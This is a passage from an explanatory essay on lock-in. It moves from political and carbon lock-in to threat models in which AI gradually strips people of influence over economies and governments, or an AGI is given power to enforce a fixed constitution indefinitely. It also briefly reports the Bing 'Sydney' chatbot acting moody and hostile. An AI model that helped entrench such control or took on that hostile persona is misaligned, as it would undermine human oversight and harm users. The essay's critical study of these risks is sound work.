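Pierson argues that lock-in should be more common in politics than in markets. In his example, someone with a bad boss can look for another job, which limits how badly a boss can behave. Someone who dislikes a law has to leave the country or persuade enough other people to change it. Many people leave that work to others because they will benefit from a successful campaign even if they do nothing. People also hesitate to join a cause until they think it will win.

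Groups that get past this stage can last a long time. Pierson cites a study by the political scientist Theda Skocpol of American voluntary associations that had each enrolled more than 1% of the population at some point. Of the 40 founded before 1900, 19 stayed above 1% for at least fifty years. Some may simply have remained popular, so their survival is only weak evidence that members or rivals were stuck with them.

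Arthur's list of sources of positive feedback leaves out political authority. People who hold power can change the rules in ways that give them more of it. Suppose two parties each need 50% of the vote to win, and the party in office raises its rival's threshold by one percentage point each term. After five terms, the rival needs 55%. Pierson adds that a very unequal contest can look peaceful, because the weaker side expects to lose and stops trying.

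Failure is also harder to see in politics. A company with a bad product loses money, and its managers can usually work out why. Politics lacks what Pierson calls "the measuring rod of price". Governments pursue many goals at once, years may pass between a vote and its effects, and people tend to ignore evidence that conflicts with what they already believe. Even when a public institution clearly performs badly, a better one seldom emerges to compete with it.

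This also answers part of Liebowitz and Margolis's argument that markets correct their mistakes. Their argument relies on investors who back a better option early and profit from it later, but nobody can patent a better constitution or raise venture capital for a fairer court system. Such investors also need property rights and courts already in place, so markets can't be counted on to produce the institutions they depend on.

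### Roads, power stations and their defenders

The energy system shows how a locked-in arrangement gains defenders. Unruh (2000), in *Understanding carbon lock-in*, argues that industrial economies became locked in to fossil fuels because their technology and institutions developed together. When a government builds roads, more people drive, and the government spends their fuel taxes and registration fees on more roads. Similarly, when regulators approve new power stations, power becomes cheaper and more reliable, people find new uses for it, and regulators approve more stations to meet the demand.

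These loops could run without anyone trying to protect them, but they also created groups with a stake in the system. In the car's early years, the Portland Cement Association, the American Automobile Association, the National Paving Brick Association and many others lobbied the US government to build roads. Their successors became known as the highway lobby. Regulators came to share the outlook of the companies they supervised, and some later went to work for them.

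Opponents of change have an advantage because their losses are concentrated. Suppose a climate rule would cost ten fuel companies $1 billion each and save 300 million people $50 each. The rule is worth having because it would save $5 billion more than it costs. But each company has a strong reason to fight it, while hardly anyone will campaign to save $50.

Unruh's examples show that the defenders exist, but they are weaker evidence of how much the defenders matter. The United States introduced a 55-mile-per-hour speed limit during the oil crises of the 1970s to save fuel, and repealed it in 1995. Many drivers disliked the limit, so it might have been repealed without any lobbying, even though the repeal looks like a system returning to its old state. To judge how much the defenders mattered, one would need to know whether the lobbies spent more when someone threatened the system, and whether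 the spending changed the result.

The United States government protected the system but did not shield individual companies from legal action. It sued General Motors under antitrust law while it continued to extend the roads and protect oil supplies. An economy can therefore be locked into a technology even if no company selling it is secure.

Unruh describes carbon lock-in as persistent but not permanent. Electric light replaced gas, which had replaced whale oil, and trucks took over from trains, which had taken over from canals. Unruh (2002) argues that escaping carbon lock-in may require forces from outside the system. Escape has been slow, and Seto (2016) reports that roughly 80% of the energy delivered worldwide still came from fossil fuels. Electric cars and solar power have since gained large markets, with considerable help from government subsidies.

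### Institutions that need people less

Carbon lock-in still leaves people in charge of the system, though some have much more influence than others. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that AI could remove human influence without any sudden seizure of power. They say economies and governments currently serve people fairly well, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions need human work to function. They think people underrate the second reason because nobody has ever seen an economy that runs without human work.

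The argument begins with competition between firms. A company can copy an AI system as many times as its computers allow, while a person takes years to train. Employers also have to pay minimum wages and social security contributions for people, and AI has few equivalent costs. If AI makes better and faster decisions, a company that insists on human approval for everything will lose business to one that doesn't. Expectations speed this up, because young people avoid training for work they think AI will take over, which leaves employers with fewer skilled people and more reason to use AI.

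Earlier machines also replaced workers, but only in particular tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved to other work. Kulveit and colleagues think AI could be different because it may eventually do nearly all mental work, including the new jobs that automation creates.

Governments face similar pressure from rival governments. They can use AI to collect taxes, write rules, watch for crime and fight wars. As they do, they depend less on the people who now do these jobs and can refuse orders.

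The next step in the argument is that institutions that need people less also answer to them less. Suppose a government collects $80 of every $100 from taxes on wages and $20 from taxes on company profits. If a tenth of workers stop working in protest, it loses $8. If AI takes over most of the work and wage taxes supply only $20 of every $100, the same protest costs the government $2. The workers may be just as angry, but the government has much less reason to give them what they want.

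Kulveit and colleagues support this step with the example of rentier states, which live largely on income such as oil revenue. These governments need little tax from their citizens, and they can keep the army and the wealthy loyal by sharing out the money. But Norway also has a lot of oil and remains a democracy. It had a strong parliament and independent courts before it found the oil, so the order of events seems to matter. Institutions built while governments needed their citizens might survive for some time after that need ends, because institutions are subject to lock-in too.

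In the last step, the strengthened institutions use their power to shape one another. Companies that profit from AI spend some of the money on lobbying and advertising, which leads to friendlier laws and more profit. Kulveit and colleagues point to the tobacco industry, which used its wealth for decades to influence governments and public attitudes. They note that AI companies already have an incentive to oppose some kinds of regulation. But that doesn't show how much influence the companies have, and the same test applies to them as to the highway lobby.

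All of this could happen without any AI system or person planning the result. A manager who replaces a department with AI wants to cut costs, and a minister who does the same wants a cheaper public service. Most of the process is therefore ordinary positive feedback, and the outcome would maintain itself. Deliberate defence begins only when those who benefit resist attempts to reverse it.

### Signs to look for

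The easiest link to check is the one between AI and income from work. Kulveit and colleagues say that the share of American output paid to labour stayed at around 60% for over a century. If AI were replacing people on a large scale, that share should fall and stay down.

A lasting fall in workers' share of income would be consistent with the argument but wouldn't prove it, because the share could fall for reasons unrelated to AI. It would also be weak evidence for the argument's later steps, because governments can remain just as responsive to workers even as that share shrinks.

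Wages could mislead in the other direction. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified projection, inspired by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which AI gradually takes over every task. Wages rise at first, then collapse before automation is complete. In such models, labor becomes more valuable while some tasks still require people, then loses that value once AI can do almost everything. Rising pay would therefore be consistent with both the argument and its opposite.

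Kulveit and colleagues also suggest measuring AI's share of output separately from labour's or capital's, the proportion of major company decisions that AI makes, and the complexity of new laws, as a sign of whether people can still follow them. These measures could show how far the process has gone, but they would be less useful for judging whether anyone could reverse it.

Kulveit and colleagues' clearest example of feedback comes from culture. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes behaved like a moody and occasionally hostile character that called itself Sydney. Users shared the conversations, newspapers wrote about them, and the text became training data. Later models from other companies, including Meta's Llama 3.1, could slip into the same character after a few lines of prompting. The harm was small, and companies now usually modify their chatbots to prevent this behavior.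 Sydney persisted because models could easily learn and reproduce its text, even though the only people who acted on purpose were trying to get rid of it.

### An institution built to enforce itself

Another argument is that people could use AI to entrench an outcome deliberately. In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of human mental work, would make it technically possible to preserve a detailed set of values, and to build institutions that pursue them competently for millions or even trillions of years.

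Rulers have had trouble making their arrangements last because they die, their successors want something else, and officials interpret instructions in their own way. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* describes how AGI might get around these problems. Decision-makers would write a constitution, train an AGI to understand it and aim to enforce it, and give the AGI enough power to do so. They would store copies of its weights in several places in case some were destroyed. As other AI systems learned and changed, the institution they set up would reload the original AGI to check that those systems still followed the constitution.

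The stored original would act like the setting on a thermostat, except that it could evaluate complicated behaviour. An institution like this would pass all four tests for a defended outcome by design, but it is doubtful whether anyone could build one.

Copying solves only part of the problem. Suppose ten sites each hold a copy, each site has a 1% chance of being destroyed in any century, and the institution replaces any copy it loses. If the sites fail independently, the chance of losing all ten in the same century is one in 100 billion billion. But a war could destroy many sites at once, and a fault in the original AGI would be present in every copy.

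The rest of the institution has to survive too. For it to have even odds of lasting a million years, its average yearly risk of collapse from all causes would have to be below about one in 1.4 million. The risk could be that low, the argument goes, because AGI could govern the whole world, leaving no rival to overthrow it and no officials to rebel. Finnveden and his co-authors therefore make their claim about an institution that most of the world's economic and military powers have agreed to create and arm. That is a demanding condition, although one very powerful government might be able to create such an institution without much agreement.

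The AGI would also have to hold the goal its makers intended, which developers can't yet guarantee even for present systems, and apply a constitution to situations nobody had foreseen. If it never learned anything new, it might misjudge a changed world, but if it kept learning, it might come to interpret its goal differently. Reloading an old copy guards against a shift in interpretation but not against misjudging a changed world.

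Supporters of the idea admit some of these difficulties. In its essay, Forethought is "not very confident" that such events will occur, though it considers them likely enough to be worth preparing for. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky listed lock-in among the weakest parts of his case that AI could make this the most important century in history, and called his own discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy".

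The two arguments could describe stages of the same process. If people gradually lost influence over a government, a small group could more easily install a permanent enforcer. But either argument could be true without the other, and evidence for one isn't necessarily evidence for the other. A falling labour share, for example, has no bearing on whether an AGI could keep the same goal for a thousand years.

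### Votes, shares and new competitors

An obvious objection to *Gradual Disempowerment* is that people could still elect governments that tax and regulate AI. Kulveit replies in *Gradual disempowerment, shell games and flinches* that this moves the problem from one institution to another. Economists trust governments to correct the economy, while people who study government may trust the economy or the culture to constrain governments. Each answer is reasonable alone, but all these institutions would be growing less reliant on people at the same time.

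A government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. People could still buy what they need, so the policy would remove much of the economic harm. But the government would no longer depend on its citizens' taxes, while paying them an income they depend on. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that the policy would make people rely more on democracy just as democracy comes under strain. This is a good reason to protect elections and courts before starting such payments, but not a reason to expect the payments to fail, since many people already live on state pensions and vote in large numbers to protect them.

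People could also own shares in the companies that profit from AI. Kulveit and colleagues cite an argument that ownership doesn't guarantee power during rapid growth, because English landowners were in a strong position when the industrial revolution began but still lost influence to entrepreneurs. The landowners lost influence because the new wealth came from factories rather than land. Someone with shares in every large company would be better placed, provided the new wealth went to publicly traded companies. Many people own no shares, though, so ownership would protect them only if governments first gave them some.

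Another objection is that competition removes incumbents, as it has repeatedly done in the market for AI models. This is a strong reply to the fear that one company's lead will compound until nobody can catch it, but a weaker reply to Kulveit and colleagues, who argue that competition itself displaces people. A company that lost its place would be replaced by one that uses AI at least as heavily, much as the road system kept growing whichever carmaker was ahead. Competition would preserve a role for people only if customers, investors or voters rewarded organisations that kept them.

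Kulveit and colleagues apply the same reasoning to countries. If some limited AI to protect their citizens' influence and fell behind economically, the most powerful economies could end up being those where people had the least say. They therefore regard most limits on AI as stopgaps unless countries agree on them internationally.

### Whether people would resist

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that scenarios like this one contain only feedback that makes matters worse. People notice what is happening to them, organise and fight back, so a model of society needs negative feedback as well. In the early nineteenth century, English textile workers known as Luddites smashed power looms, and farm workers later destroyed threshing machines. In 2023, American screenwriters went on strike and won limits on how studios could use AI.

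Jedlička also expects different countries to take different paths. The European Union has strong traditions of labour protection and market regulation, China's Communist Party keeps tight control over companies and public debate, and the United States has relied more on voluntary measures. A process that finished in one of them could stall in another, which makes a "global and permanent" loss of influence less likely.

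If enough people believe that AI is about to take control of society, they may resist before it can, and their resistance could slow, redirect or stop it. Jedlička calls a sudden social change of this kind a "social singularity", by analogy with the technological singularity, a predicted point at which AI's progress transforms everything.

These are good reasons to doubt a smooth slide into powerlessness, but weaker evidence that resistance would succeed. Jedlička acknowledges that machine-breaking often had only a short-lived direct impact, and that a government that suppressed a revolt could end up more secure than before. The screenwriters' success also fits Kulveit and colleagues' account, since studios still needed writers. A strike by people whose work AI could already do would have much less force, so the timing of any resistance matters a lot.

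Kulveit and colleagues also discuss negative feedback, including regulation, protest and revolution, and explain why each might weaken. For instance, a government with AI surveillance and autonomous weapons could detect unrest early and suppress it without asking soldiers to fire on their neighbours. But they write much less about resistance that starts before a government has these tools.

Jedlička does add a group with a reason to defend the result, which the gradual argument mostly lacks. Employees of AI companies, their suppliers and other people whose incomes depend on the technology could form what he calls an "AI-loyalist" bloc, a modern counterpart to the highway lobby. People who had lost work or independence might then organise against it. Such blocs are a prediction, which researchers could test by comparing the political activity of people whose incomes depend on AI with that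 of similar people whose incomes don't.

The hardest claim to assess is that the loss of influence would be irreversible. Kulveit and colleagues argue that it would be, because AI would weaken the powers people now use to correct their institutions: striking, withholding taxes, voting, refusing orders and, in the last resort, revolting. People might also have lost the skills they would need to run things without AI.

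But this explains only why the public might be unable to undo the change. An economy run by AI could still break down for other reasons, such as war, an energy shortage or a fault shared by many of its systems, and people might regain influence in the confusion. Kulveit and colleagues also don't say where the point of no return lies, and they list finding such thresholds as an open research question.
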